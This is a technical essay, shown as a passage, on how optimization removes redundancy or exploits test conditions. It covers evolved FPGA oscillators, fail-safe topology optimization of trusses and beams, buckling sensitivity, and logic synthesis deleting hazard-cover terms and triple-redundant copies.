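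Layzell included the amplitude term, which rewarded any strong output, to give the search a starting point. In preliminary runs he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillations, but a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so the search had nothing to build on.

Of 20 runs, 10 produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well even though their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that some of these were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the circuit board's copper tracks as an aerial. The amplitude term rewarded the amplification of any signal. The radio signals also seem to have stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds of each test, long enough to score well on the frequency term.

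Layzell chose the 60 Hz limit so that the score would not count hum from the 50 Hz mains supply as oscillation. The limit did not guard against radio signals, which he had apparently not expected. A longer test might have exposed the fluctuating frequency, but it would have slowed the search.

The genuine oscillators were fragile too. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even if the iron was switched off, apparently because of a tiny disturbance in the power supply. If he reloaded the circuit, it worked whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if he set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that only this sequence produced.

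In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because their current flowed to ground through it. He confirmed this explanation with a simulation in which a resistor replaced the oscilloscope. This kind of dependence is particularly awkward for safety testing because the measuring equipment is present in every test but often absent in use, so repeating the test on the same bench would not reveal it.

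Researchers at Bell Labs had meanwhile evolved oscillators on FPGAs that met their target in another misleading way. According to *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), the circuits "alias a harmonic of the target frequency". A harmonic is a whole-number multiple of a frequency, and aliasing occurs when a test takes readings of a signal too rarely to follow it. For example, a test that takes 1,000 readings a second can get the same readings from a 900 Hz wave as from a 100 Hz wave, so a circuit that runs nine times too fast would get a perfect score. Layzell avoided such errors by using a converter that measured frequency directly, but this did not prevent the problem with radio signals.

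The frequency of the Bell Labs oscillators also varied with the temperature and the individual chip. The researchers often got more and better solutions when they ran the chip's transistors below the specified voltage, but manufacturers normally guarantee a chip only within its specified range.

In the radio and the Bell Labs circuits, the score failed to predict what the circuit would do, and a protective function can be just as easy to mismeasure. For instance, if an alarm circuit's score depends only on whether its output goes high during a test fire, a circuit that responds to interference from the test equipment could pass.

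### The same effects on modern chips

Experiments of this kind largely stopped because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's type of chip and later FPGAs had secret, often encrypted configuration formats. In 2015, other researchers demonstrated that they had worked out the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) used this chip to check whether the old findings still held.

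A simple, hand-designed oscillator without a clock ran at frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model in the same conditions, a spread of about 6%. An unclocked circuit's behavior can therefore depend on the individual chip even if no optimizer designed it.

Whitley and colleagues then evolved a pulse oscillator, scoring each candidate by how close its number of pulses in one second came to a target. The best circuit met the target, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, which the score did not penalize. On two other chips of the same model it produced no output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. When they chilled it to 7 °C, the output appeared only after several minutes, as the chip approached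 its normal temperature. In both cases the evolved behaviour returned once the chip was back at its normal temperature.

This is much worse than the 7% loss Thompson measured, though he had moved his circuit only within one chip. Part of the difference is probably due to the task. A tone discriminator works if it switches anywhere between 1 and 10 kHz, so a fairly large shift does no harm, whereas an oscillator has to hit one frequency with almost no margin.

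*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports repeating the tone discriminator experiment on an iCE40, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as previous approaches. Speed was also the main obstacle in *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024). With conventional tools, preparing each new circuit for the chip could take hours or days, so evolving hundreds of circuits over thousands of generations would have taken years. The researchers made parts of the circuit directly rewritable, which cut the total time to hours or days. Their unclocked circuits did not respond exactly the same way each time, even on the same chip with the same input.

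These experiments don't show that commercial chip tools, which normally keep the rules of digital design, exploit such effects. Gordon and Bentley noted in their survey that unconstrained evolution had not yet led to any significant practical application, and that evolution worked well only on small problems. Whitley and colleagues add that most researchers prefer to evolve circuits in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device. The experiments do show a limit of testing that also applies to larger systems. If every test uses the same chip in the same room, a circuit that works only under those conditions can score as well as one that works in general.

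### Scoring on several chips at once

As a remedy, Thompson proposed in his original paper to score each configuration on about ten chips from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and reward it for working on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He warned that this might not work, since no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

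Gordon and Bentley report that he later took the final population of the tone experiment and evolved it further on five chips kept at the limits of the permitted conditions. These conditions covered temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and packaging, the electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is encouraging for such a small set of chips, but one failure in five would be far too many for a safety system.

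Thompson and Layzell (2000) repeated the task in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. According to Gordon and Bentley, they again scored circuits across a range of conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the search could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock. A digital simulation of the design behaved exactly like the real circuit, whereas no simulation had reproduced the original tone discriminator.

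The search thus produced a circuit that a digital simulator could describe, although nobody had required this. One likely reason is that an external clock keeps its frequency when the chip warms up or the circuit moves to another chip, while the chip's internal delays change. Testing across conditions would then have favored circuits that used the clock. But Thompson and Layzell introduced the wider tests and the clock together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The simulation also showed many transient signals that conventional designers would avoid.

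A circuit can lose its robustness if the tests change. Stoica and colleagues, whose work Gordon and Bentley also describe, took circuits that worked at normal temperatures but degraded or failed at extreme ones, and evolved them further at the extremes. All of them recovered, but after 200 generations they often performed worse under normal conditions, where they had once worked perfectly. The researchers had stopped testing at normal temperatures, so selection no longer favored circuits that worked there. This is a closer example than Thompson's experiment of redesign removing a protective property, because these circuits had the property beforehand.

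Varying the tests from one generation to the next may not be enough either. Miller and Thomson tried to evolve small multiplier circuits using only part of the table of correct answers. The circuits failed on the rest, even when the researchers randomly selected new test cases every generation. A circuit could apparently lose its ability to handle one case while being tested on others. An incomplete table was enough for some circuits that calculated square roots, but the missing cases mattered less to their scores.

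Stoica and colleagues had more success when they added a full set of tests at the end. They evolved small logic gates from transistors, testing different members of the population under different voltages, temperatures and models of the manufacturing process. They then ran the full set of tests on the finished designs, and only some passed them all. The designs that had gone through the full set also worked when the team had them made as custom chips.

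### Evolving tolerance to faults

Researchers can test evolving circuits with faults, just as they can test them at different temperatures. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, Thompson suggested making fault tolerance part of the task instead of adding the usual redundant parts. He tried this on a robot controller that stored its rules in a small memory. The faults were memory bits stuck permanently at 0 or 1.

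To save time, Thompson tested only the single fault that seemed likely to do the most damage in each generation. As Gordon and Bentley recount, the controllers could already tolerate most single faults before he introduced any. They at first lost some of this tolerance when he began testing, because the search concentrated on the worst fault, but it eventually produced controllers that could tolerate any single fault. If Thompson had stopped the search early, the controller would have coped better with the fault he was testing and worse with others.

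The initial tolerance probably came from mutation. Mutation randomly changes a few bits in each offspring, much as a fault might, so circuits that still work after such changes tend to leave more successful offspring. But a circuit can also become less sensitive to mutations by using fewer cells, because changing an unused cell does no harm. Thompson suggested that this may be why the working core of his tone discriminator was so small. The pressure that makes a circuit tolerant of random damage can therefore favour a design with few working parts over one with spares.

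Instead of using evolutionary search, Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, trained a neural network to set the logic gates of a simulated circuit and reset them after damage. In one test, they permanently forced 20% of the gates to zero. A network trained only on undamaged circuits preserved just part of the circuit's accuracy, while one trained on damaged circuits recovered most of the loss. The network achieved over 99.99% recovery from errors it could overwrite, even when the damage was up to five times as large as any in training.

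Unlike in the multiplier experiments, tolerance here extended well beyond the tested conditions. But the circuits existed only in simulation, where the physical effects that Thompson's circuit relied on cannot occur. They were also not very accurate, even when undamaged. When multiplying two six-bit numbers, they got only about 84% of the output bits right on inputs not used in training.

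## What happens to spare strength when software shapes a structure?

Engineers can predict how a steel frame will bend far more reliably than Thompson could predict his chips' behavior, so software that shapes structures works mainly by simulation. The usual method is topology optimization, which has spread from scientific software to ordinary computer-aided design programs (Kranz, 2025, *Stress-Based Topology Optimization Considering Uncertainties or Partial Damage*).

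An optimized structure usually has little or no redundancy unless the calculation includes damage. Researchers have included damage in some calculations since the 1970s, but this takes more material and computing time, and it protects only against the kinds of damage they specify.

### How the software places material

Hederberg and Thore (2021), in *Topology optimization for fail-safe designs using moving morphable components*, use a cantilever as their main example. This is a beam attached to a wall at its left end, with a load pulling down on its right end. They divide a rectangle into 180 by 60 small elements and give each of these 10,800 elements a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The problem is then:

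minimize C(ρ) = FᵀU, subject to V(ρ) ≤ αV₀

F lists the forces on the structure and U lists the distances its points move, so C, called the compliance, is the load multiplied by how far it sinks. A stiffer structure has a lower compliance. V is the volume of material, V₀ is the volume of the whole rectangle, and α is the share of the rectangle that the structure may fill. The program finds U by solving K(ρ)U = F, where the matrix K combines the stiffness of all the elements.

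A solid steel part can't have elements of half density, so the program makes them a poor use of material. It multiplies the stiffness of solid steel by the cube of an element's density, ρ³, so a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. Elements therefore tend to end up either solid or empty.

The program starts with the same density everywhere. In each round, it calculates how the structure bends and how much the compliance would fall if each element became slightly denser. It then moves material from the elements where it helps least to those where it helps most. A filter averages the densities of neighbouring elements to prevent checkerboard patterns. After enough rounds, the grey rectangle becomes a truss-like framework of struts. An element that would carry load only after another part had broken does not lower the calculated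 compliance, so the program removes its material.

### Why there is no member to spare

The theory behind these shapes dates to 1904, when the Australian engineer A. G. M. Michell studied how little material can carry given loads to given supports. Fairclough, He and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adaptive topology optimization of fail-safe truss structures* that optimal trusses of this kind have no redundancy, so removing any one bar makes them collapse. Engineers call such a truss statically determinate because they can calculate the force in every bar from the balance of forces at the joints alone.

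A spare bar never saves material when a truss has only one load to carry. If a truss has a spare bar, some pattern of tension and compression balances at every joint without any load. A designer can add or subtract a little of this pattern from the forces in the truss, and it will still carry its load. The material each bar needs is proportional to its length times its force, so either one of these changes reduces the total or neither affects it. The designer can keep making a change that doesn't increase the total until the force in some bar reaches zero, and then remove that bar.

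The argument fails when a structure must carry several different loads, because a bar that is unneeded under one load may be essential under another. An optimized bridge may therefore have more bars than the minimum, but the extra ones may not be in the right places or thick enough to help if another bar breaks.

Jansen and colleagues observed in 2014 that designs from topology optimization often resemble statically determinate structures, which makes them especially vulnerable to local damage. For example, when Hederberg and Thore removed a square patch about a fifth of the beam's height across from the worst possible place in their cantilever, its compliance rose from 202 to 8,628. The load would sink about 43 times as far as on the intact beam, and a real beam would fail long before that.

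### The cost of surviving one broken bar

Suppose a load hangs from n equal parallel bars, which need a total cross-section of A to hold it. If the structure must survive the loss of any one bar, the other n − 1 must provide A, so each bar needs A/(n − 1) and the total is A × n/(n − 1). That is 2A for two bars and 1.25A for five. If the calculation doesn't test the loss of a bar, the lightest design has a total of exactly A.

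This formula assumes that the broken bar gives way slowly. When a bar snaps, the load drops, picks up speed and swings past its new resting position. *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design* (Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby, 2025) found that all current tools for this kind of optimization leave out the swing. The tools use static analysis, which calculates the forces after everything has come to rest.

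With five bars, each carries 20% of the load. If one breaks, each of the other four carries 25% once the load has settled. Before that, if the bars are elastic, the break is instantaneous and nothing damps the motion, the force in each remaining bar peaks at 30%, as far above 25% as it started below. For n bars, the total material needed is then A × (n + 1)/(n − 1).

| Number of bars | Material needed if one breaks slowly | Material needed if one snaps |
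|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 × minimum | 3.00 × minimum |
| 3 | 1.50 × minimum | 2.00 × minimum |
| 5 | 1.25 × minimum | 1.50 × minimum |
| 10 | 1.11 × minimum | 1.22 × minimum |
| 100 | 1.01 × minimum | 1.02 × minimum |

A five-bar design that just passes the static test would therefore be too weak if a bar snapped, and the remaining bars might fail in turn. Real bars take time to break and real structures have damping, so the last column is an upper limit for this simple model. Engineers often allow for the swing by multiplying the load by a standard factor, but Whiteside and colleagues report that the factors in different guidelines are inconsistent and generally too cautious.

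Redundancy takes more material when the bars can't simply share the load. Fairclough and colleagues give the example of a weight held out from a wall by two diagonal bars, one sloping up to the wall and one sloping down. Each diagonal uses 1 unit of material. To survive the loss of either diagonal, the truss needs a horizontal bar between them, which uses 1 unit and carries nothing while both diagonals are intact. Each diagonal also needs twice as much material, because it would have to carry twice its usual force if the other failed. The total rises from 2 units to 5.

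As with a bridge's cross members, whether this cost is worthwhile depends on how likely a failure is. Whiteside and colleagues describe work by da Silva and colleagues, who minimized the cost of construction plus the expected cost of failure. They gave each bar an extra chance of failing for reasons outside the calculation, such as a design or construction error. When this chance was small, the truss with the lowest total cost had no redundancy. When it was large, the program added spare members without any rule requiring them. With an extra chance of 1 in 1,000, the best truss cost 2% more to build than one designed without this allowance, and with a chance of 1 in 10 it cost nearly four times as much. The extra chance is hard to set because nobody can measure the likelihood of an unknown error very well.

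### Removing a patch of material

A program can test a truss by removing its bars one at a time. This doesn't work directly in topology optimization, because there are no bars until the program has formed them. Jansen and colleagues solved this problem by removing a square patch of material instead. Hamann and Kriegesmann (2026), in *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks*, state their method in this form:

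minimize the largest of c₁, c₂, …, c_N, subject to a fixed volume of material

Here c_j is the compliance of the structure with patch j missing. In each round the program removes each patch in turn, calculates the compliance and puts the patch back. It then adjusts the densities to improve the worst result. A single thick strut does badly because removing one patch can cut through it, so the program divides the material into several thinner struts some distance apart.

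Jansen and colleagues placed a patch at almost every element, which required thousands of simulations in each round. According to Whiteside and colleagues, Zhou and Fleury later extended the method to three dimensions, using cubes instead of squares. They placed the cubes side by side without overlap, which greatly reduced the number of damage cases. On one cantilever, their method used 108 patches, compared with 7,701 for Jansen's, and produced a similar-looking design.

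However, a coarse grid of cubes leaves some damage untested, which an optimizer can exploit. Suppose a square strut is as wide as a cube and centered on the line where four cubes meet. Each cube then removes only a quarter of the strut's cross-section, so the calculation never cuts the strut completely. Hederberg and Thore cite a later study that found this method sensitive to damage in places it had not tested.

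Hederberg and Thore found a similar weakness even with a patch at every element. They optimized their cantilever against 10,800 fixed patches, and the worst compliance during the optimization was 371. They then tested the finished beam with patches on a grid twice as fine in each direction. The worst compliance was 497, about a third higher, although the new patches were the same size and only slightly displaced.

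Their own method lets the patches move. For each version of the beam, a second optimizer pushes the patches to wherever they do the most harm, while the main one improves the beam against the worst of them. They started 60 patches at different points because a patch can get stuck in a position that is bad but not the worst. The three beams compare as follows, all with the same limit on material:

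| Beam designed for | Compliance when intact | Worst compliance in the fine test | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 202 | 8,628 | about 3 minutes |
| 10,800 fixed patches | 245 | 497 | about 5,542 minutes |
| 60 moving patches | 272 | 446 | about 23 minutes |

Because material is limited, protecting the beam against damage makes it more flexible when intact. The beam designed for moving patches bends about a third more than the ordinary beam in normal use, but only about a twentieth as much after the worst damage.

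The search with moving patches found almost exactly the worst damage in this case. With only 30 patches, each twice as wide, it reported a worst compliance of 637, while the fine test found 844. The finished beam was still about as good as the others designed for that patch size. This suggests that a search for the worst damage can produce a good design even when it overestimates that design's safety. Hederberg and Thore noticed that earlier researchers had seldom checked their finished structures independently.

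All of these beams have an unprotected area around the load. If damage removed the point where the load is attached, no arrangement of the remaining material could hold the load, so the researchers excluded damage there. An engineer who uses such a design has to protect that area in some other way, for example with a second attachment.

### Bundles of thin bars

For trusses, Fairclough and colleagues minimize the total volume of the bars while requiring that, in each damage case, some set of forces can balance the load without exceeding any bar's strength or placing any force on the damaged bars. The forces can differ between cases, but each bar must keep the same thickness in all of them.

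A full calculation is very large because it must include a separate force for every possible bar in every damage case. Fairclough and colleagues therefore start with only short bars between neighbouring joints and no damage. They solve this smaller problem, then add some of the worst damage cases that the design would not survive, skipping any that closely resemble one just added. They also add possible bars that could reduce the volume. They repeat these steps until there are no more cases or bars to add, at which point the design is as light as one from the full calculation.

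On the largest problem solvable both ways, this method took 43 seconds instead of about half an hour. The biggest problem overall had 16,290 possible bars and 16,291 cases, but the program never had to handle more than 1,765 bars and 305 cases at once. A designer can therefore require protection against thousands of failures without calculating each one in every round.

The faster method also made it possible to study the effect of giving the optimizer more freedom. In the earlier example of a weight held out from a wall, the extra material needed to survive the loss of any one bar fell steadily as the program was allowed to attach bars at more points along the wall. By extrapolation, the volume with infinitely many points would be within 0.07% of the volume needed without any protection.

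The program had replaced each of the two original diagonals with a bundle of very thin bars lying almost side by side. By the formula for parallel bars, a bundle of 100 needs only 1% extra material to survive the loss of one. The truss still meets the requirement as written, but a lorry that hits one bar in a bundle will probably hit all of them.

Whether the bundles are a fault depends on the danger. A bundle can work well against cracks, since a crack in one bar doesn't spread to the next. Bridge members built from separate components have a similar internal redundancy. For explosions and collisions, Fairclough and colleagues argue that the distance between members matters, and that a building designer would probably count a bundle as one member. Losing a whole bundle is then a common-mode failure.

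They therefore changed the damage case so that it removes every bar passing through a circle. On a square cantilever with 81 joints, the choice of damage case made a large difference to the extra material:

| Damage case | Bars only between neighbouring joints | Bars between any joints |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of any one bar | 66% extra | 17% extra |
| Loss of all bars in a circle | 85% extra | 79% extra |

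Keeping the one-bar rule but switching to the more flexible program would cut the overhead of redundancy from 66% to 17%. Much of that reduction comes from placing bars so close together that one accident could break several, so the lower figure would overstate the gain in efficiency.

The size of the circle also matters. In the same example, a tiny increase in its radius removed one more bar near the load and raised the necessary volume by 28%. Fairclough and colleagues recommend further studies to define suitable damage for each application, since neither the optimizer nor the mathematics can determine it.

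They also tried a method closer to ordinary engineering practice on a bridge-like structure. They designed a separate truss for the loss of each of its four supports, then combined the four designs by giving every bar the greatest thickness it had in any of them. The result was heavier than their optimized design and would probably not survive damage in places they hadn't considered. In frames with rigid joints, this method can fail even for the damage it is meant to cover. According to Whiteside and colleagues, Lüdeker and Kriegesmann found that the combined frame shares its load differently from the separate designs, so some members can still become overloaded after a break.

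### A neural-network shortcut

To avoid most of the damage calculations, Hamann and Kriegesmann, at Hamburg University of Technology, trained a neural network to turn an ordinary optimized design into a fail-safe one, much as other networks turn a sketch into a photograph. For training, they computed 12,417 pairs, each with an ordinary and a fail-safe solution to the same problem. The first network learned to draw the fail-safe design, while a second network learned to distinguish its drawings from the computed ones.

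The drawings often contained struts that ended in mid-air or loads with nothing beneath them. A short conventional optimization then joined the pieces. It had to keep roughly the original amount of material in each region, or it would have moved the material back into an ordinary design without spare struts.

On test problems similar to those used in training, the network's designs had a median compliance reduction of 96% after the worst damage, compared with the ordinary designs. But their median compliance was still 85% higher than that of designs from the full method. The high median reduction is also a poor guide to the safety of any single design, since in 3.55% of cases the network's design did worse after damage than the ordinary design it was meant to improve. These designs usually lacked redundancy in some critical place.

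Another test removed whole struts instead of square patches. By this test, the network's designs were only 9% worse than the full method's. But in 5% of cases, the full method's designs did worse than ordinary ones. In some of these designs, a strut lay between two neighbouring patches, so neither patch cut it completely and the optimizer never calculated the effect of losing the whole strut.

A trained network takes about 46 minutes to produce a design, compared with about five hours for the full method on the same computer. But preparing the training examples took so long that the network would have to produce 15,563 designs before it saved any time overall. It also transferred poorly to new problems. For a beam with unfamiliar proportions, supports and loads, it produced a design that had extra struts but performed far worse when damaged than the full method's design. It did worse still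 when the size of the damaged patch changed, because the network has no input for that size.

A simpler shortcut, which doesn't require simulating damage, limits how much material the program may put in any small area, so the program has to make many thin struts. Hamann and Kriegesmann tried this on 44 of their test problems. When they removed whole struts, the median compliance was 18% lower than for the network's designs, but the method did much worse when they removed square patches, and it needed careful adjustment for each problem. They conclude that their own network is unsuitable for safety-critical use without careful validation. An engineer could still use either shortcut for a first draft and then test it by removing material. This takes far less computing than a full optimization.

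### Partial damage

In some calculations, a structure that can lose a bar entirely cannot cope with the same bar being weakened. *On stress-constrained fail-safe structural optimization considering partial damage* (Dou and Stolpe, 2021) analysed a three-bar truss and found that partial damage to one bar could require a worse design than its complete removal.

A thin bar stretches as much as the structure around it. Suppose corrosion has eaten away 99% of a steel bar's cross-section, and the joints at its ends move apart by 0.2% of its length. The stress in the remaining steel is the stretch times the material's stiffness, or about 400 megapascals, however thin the bar is. If the limit is 250 megapascals, the bar exceeds it even though it carries almost no load. The optimizer has to thicken the other bars until the whole truss stretches less. If the bar is missing, it has no stress to limit,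 and the truss can be lighter.

In their review, Whiteside and colleagues show that the volume needed in the three-bar example keeps rising as damage to one bar approaches 99%, then drops suddenly when the bar is gone. They suggest that such results may be too cautious, since the failure of an almost useless bar need not endanger the rest of the structure.

The effect also depends on the material model. Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby (2026), in *Fail-safe optimization concerning partial damage*, repeated the example with a model in which an overloaded bar yields but keeps carrying as much load as it can. The sudden jump disappeared. Mild steel behaves somewhat like this, so for many buildings the jump probably comes from the elastic model and its stress limit. A brittle material can't yield in the same way, and a fragment that breaks off may cause further damage.

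Engineers may therefore need to test several degrees of damage. A later study of tubular frames, *Fail-safe optimization of tubular frame structures under stress and eigenfrequency requirements* (Dou and Stolpe, 2022), included thinning by corrosion and a gap in the middle of a member. The gap leaves two loose ends that can vibrate in ways the intact member cannot. Deleting the whole member from the model would leave out these vibrations.

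### Buckling and small imperfections

Optimization can also make a structure fragile without removing any part of it. In the early 1970s, the structural engineer J. M. T. Thompson (not the Thompson who evolved circuits) showed that optimizing a structure against buckling can make it very sensitive to small imperfections.

For example, a square steel tube standing on end may bow sideways under too much load, or its thin walls may wrinkle. If the tube's length and the amount of steel are fixed, a wider tube has thinner walls. The load that makes the whole tube bow is then proportional to the square of its width, while the load that wrinkles the walls is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the width. Making the tube 10% wider raises the bowing load by 21% and lowers the wrinkling load by 32%. An optimizer that maximizes the lower of the two loads will therefore choose the width at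 which they are equal.

At that width, the two kinds of buckling can reinforce each other. If a tube is slightly bent from the start, one wall carries extra pressure, wrinkles early and loses stiffness. The tube then bends further, which puts still more pressure on that wall. As a result, the tube can fail well below the load calculated for a perfectly straight one. A tube whose two buckling loads are further apart has a lower calculated strength but may be stronger in practice.

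Very small imperfections can matter a lot. In the most sensitive structures, the loss of strength is roughly proportional to the square root of the size of the imperfection. If a 1-millimetre error reduces strength by 20%, a quarter-millimetre error still reduces it by about 10%. More precise manufacturing therefore helps less than one might expect.

A calculation for a perfect shape can greatly overestimate the strength of a real structure. Imperfections can cut the load that a thin cylinder bears along its length to a fifth of the theoretical value or less. In the 1960s a lattice dome in Bucharest collapsed at about 40% of the load at which a perfect dome would have buckled. Neither example is evidence about software, because engineers had built such structures long before topology optimization existed.

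Buckling is a particular problem for the bundles that Fairclough and colleagues found. If a designer splits a solid bar into 100 thin bars with the same total cross-section and doesn't tie them together, the bundle buckles at a hundredth of the load that would buckle the solid bar. Fairclough and colleagues didn't account for this loss because they gave each bar a fixed strength in compression, whatever its thickness.

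A designer can avoid the worst of these problems by including likely imperfections in the simulation or by keeping the buckling loads apart. But either method is harder to combine with protection against damage. Tests and simulations of flat trusses have shown that buckling in single members can be critical once a collapse begins. Whiteside and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had yet accounted for this kind of failure in fail-safe topology optimization.

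### Generative design in practice

Commercial programs often offer topology optimization and related methods as "generative design." In Autodesk Fusion, for example, users mark the regions that the program must preserve, such as bolt holes and mounting surfaces, and the spaces it must leave clear. They also enter the loads and can set a minimum safety factor. These settings protect the marked regions and keep a margin against the loads entered. They don't require the part to survive a broken strut, because the safety factor applies to the intact shape.

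Some specialist software does account for damage. Altair's OptiStruct has an option based on the method with cubes. The user only has to choose the cube size, and the program places the cubes and runs the damage cases in parallel. Designing this way remains uncommon. *Topology optimization method of continuum structure considering fail-safe design under stress constraints* (2025), a paper with authors from two Chinese nuclear power companies, states that existing methods often overlook how local damage affects safety.

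NASA has used generative design to make what it calls evolved structures, mostly brackets and mounts for scientific instruments. In the agency's account from 2023, a designer first marks the surfaces where the part meets the spacecraft and any space that must stay clear, such as the path of a laser beam. The software then produces a shape, and engineers analyse it with NASA's standard software and procedures to find where it might fail. Ryan McClelland, the engineer who leads the work, said that people still need to check the designs because the algorithms sometimes make structures too thin. He also reported that stress concentrations in the evolved structures were much lower than in parts designed by experts.

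Those lower stresses are a safety benefit, since cracks tend to start where stress is concentrated. An optimized part can therefore be less likely to break than the part it replaces, yet have less spare strength if a strut does break. Analyzing the intact part under launch loads can confirm the lower stresses, but an engineer has to remove a strut and repeat the calculation to check the spare strength. For many instrument brackets, spare strength may not be worth the extra weight, especially if the mission can tolerate losing the instrument.

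There appears to be no documented case of a structure failing in service because topology optimization had removed its redundancy. This is mildly reassuring, because companies have used the method for decades, including on airliners. But engineers normally redraw the computed shape, add margins and check the result against building or aviation rules, so the record reflects their work as well as the software's. A missing load path also makes no difference until something else breaks, and investigators may then blame the crack or collision that started the failure.

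## Do chip design tools delete protective logic?

Chip design tools do delete protective logic, often by default. Logic synthesis only has to preserve the outputs that a fault-free circuit gives for each input. Duplicate logic, like a spare bar in a truss, takes up space without improving the design's score.

Engineers have known this for decades and can mark the parts that the tools must leave alone. But the copies that survive synthesis can still fail together because of how other software connects them or places them on the chip.

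### An extra gate that prevents a false output

The smallest example is a switch that passes on b when a is 1, and c when a is 0:

f = ab + a'c

Here ab is 1 when a and b are both 1, the plus sign means "or", and a' is the opposite of a. If b and c are both 1, the output should be 1 whatever a is. But when a changes from 1 to 0, ab drops to 0 almost at once, while a' rises slightly later because its signal passes through an inverter. Both terms are briefly 0, so the output drops to 0 until a' rises. Engineers call this false pulse a glitch, and they call the flaw that allows it a hazard.

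A course note from the National University of Singapore gives the usual remedy, which is to add a term that covers the change:

f = ab + a'c + bc

When b and c are both 1, the term bc keeps the output at 1 while a changes. It never affects the final value, because whenever bc is 1, either a is 1 and ab is 1, or a is 0 and a'c is 1. Removing bc leaves all eight rows of the truth table the same, so a program that looks for the fewest terms will delete it.

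The chip distributor Macnica uses the same circuit to warn engineers that ordinary synthesis deletes the extra term unless they set the tool to keep it. Tests can easily miss the resulting glitch because its length depends on the temperature, the supply voltage and the manufacturing process. A device may work in an air-conditioned laboratory and become unstable in summer, and a later production batch with faster transistors may also behave differently.

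Usually the deletion does no harm, because most digital circuits read their signals only at the ticks of a clock, by which time any glitch has passed. The NASA Office of Logic Design's *Design Guidelines and Criteria for Space Flight Digital Electronics* says that hazards are normally no concern in a circuit with a single clock. They become dangerous when the signal is used as a clock, because the circuit may count a glitch as an extra tick. According to the guidelines, reviewers often find hazards that the designer didn't know about, including some created by synthesis tools.

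NASA's example is a majority voter that produces a clock signal. The usual formula for a voter is ab + bc + ac, which is 1 when at least two inputs are 1. If radiation flips a from 1 to 0 while b and c are 1, the term bc keeps the output at 1. But a tool could replace this formula with ab + c(a ⊕ b), where a ⊕ b is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. The two formulas have the same truth table, but in the second, ab can fall before c(a ⊕ b) rises when a flips. The output may then dip briefly, and the circuit it clocks may wrongly take an extra step.

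Making a circuit small generally conflicts with making it glitch-free. A prime implicant is a term, such as ab, that guarantees an output of 1 but would not if any letter were removed. Jukna's *Notes on Hazard-Free Boolean Circuits* proves that a circuit of ordinary gates, with inverters only at its inputs, avoids hazards only if it produces all the prime implicants of its function, along with the corresponding terms for an output of 0. The switch has three prime implicants (ab, a'c and bc), but a minimizer needs only two of them to get the truth table right. A program can still pursue both aims, and *Espresso-HF* (Theobald, Nowick and Wu, 1996) presents a minimizer whose results are free of hazards.

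### The arithmetic of triple modular redundancy

In triple modular redundancy (TMR), the protection is two whole extra copies of a circuit and a voter. Engineers often use it in space, where a single energetic particle can flip a stored bit. Suppose each copy works with probability R, the copies fail independently, and the voter is perfect. The chance that all three work is R³, and the chance that exactly two work is 3R²(1 − R). The system works in both cases, so its reliability is:

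3R² − 2R³

If R is 99%, the result is about 99.97%. The chance of failure falls from 1% to about 0.03%, but the benefit is smaller when the copies are less reliable:

| Chance that one copy fails | Chance that the triplicated system fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |

The last row matters on long missions. *Synchronization Voter Insertion Algorithms for FPGA Designs Using Triple Modular Redundancy* (Johnson, 2010) models the reliability of one copy as R = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and t is time. If a copy lasts 1,000 days on average, three copies are more reliable than one for the first 693 days and less reliable after that. The triplicated system lasts only 833 days on average, because it fails once two of its three copies have failed.

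Repair can make a triplicated system last much longer. The circuit in most FPGAs depends on a configuration memory, and engineers can repeatedly rewrite that memory from a protected original, a process called scrubbing. If a repair takes 10 days on average, which gives the same ratio of repair rate to failure rate as in Johnson's example, the triplicated system lasts about 17,500 days.

A repaired copy also has to catch up with the others. Johnson describes three counters that run side by side, with voters only at their outputs. A fault freezes the third counter at 8 while the others count on. After the repair it resumes from 8, so it stays behind. The voters still output the correct count, but a fault in either of the other counters would now leave no reliable majority. Putting voters inside the feedback loop fixes this, because each counter then calculates its next number from the majority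 value.

Johnson compared seven ways of placing these extra voters automatically. Compared with triplication without voters, the best method for speed lengthened the slowest signal path by 8.5% on average and added 29.6% to the area. Another added only 3.4% to the area but lengthened the path by 14.9%. Removing the voters from the loop would therefore make the circuit smaller and faster, and it would still pass every test run without faults.

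The formula also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing on its own, and a single event has a 0.1% chance of disabling two copies at once. The system's chance of failure rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%, so a rare common-mode failure can account for most of the remaining risk.

### How three copies become one

Johnson reports that triple modular redundancy (TMR) makes a circuit on an FPGA three to six times as large. A synthesis tool can recover most of the added area by merging the redundant copies. According to YosysHQ's manual page for *opt_merge*, a step in the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, the program merges two cells into one if they have the same type and the same input signals.

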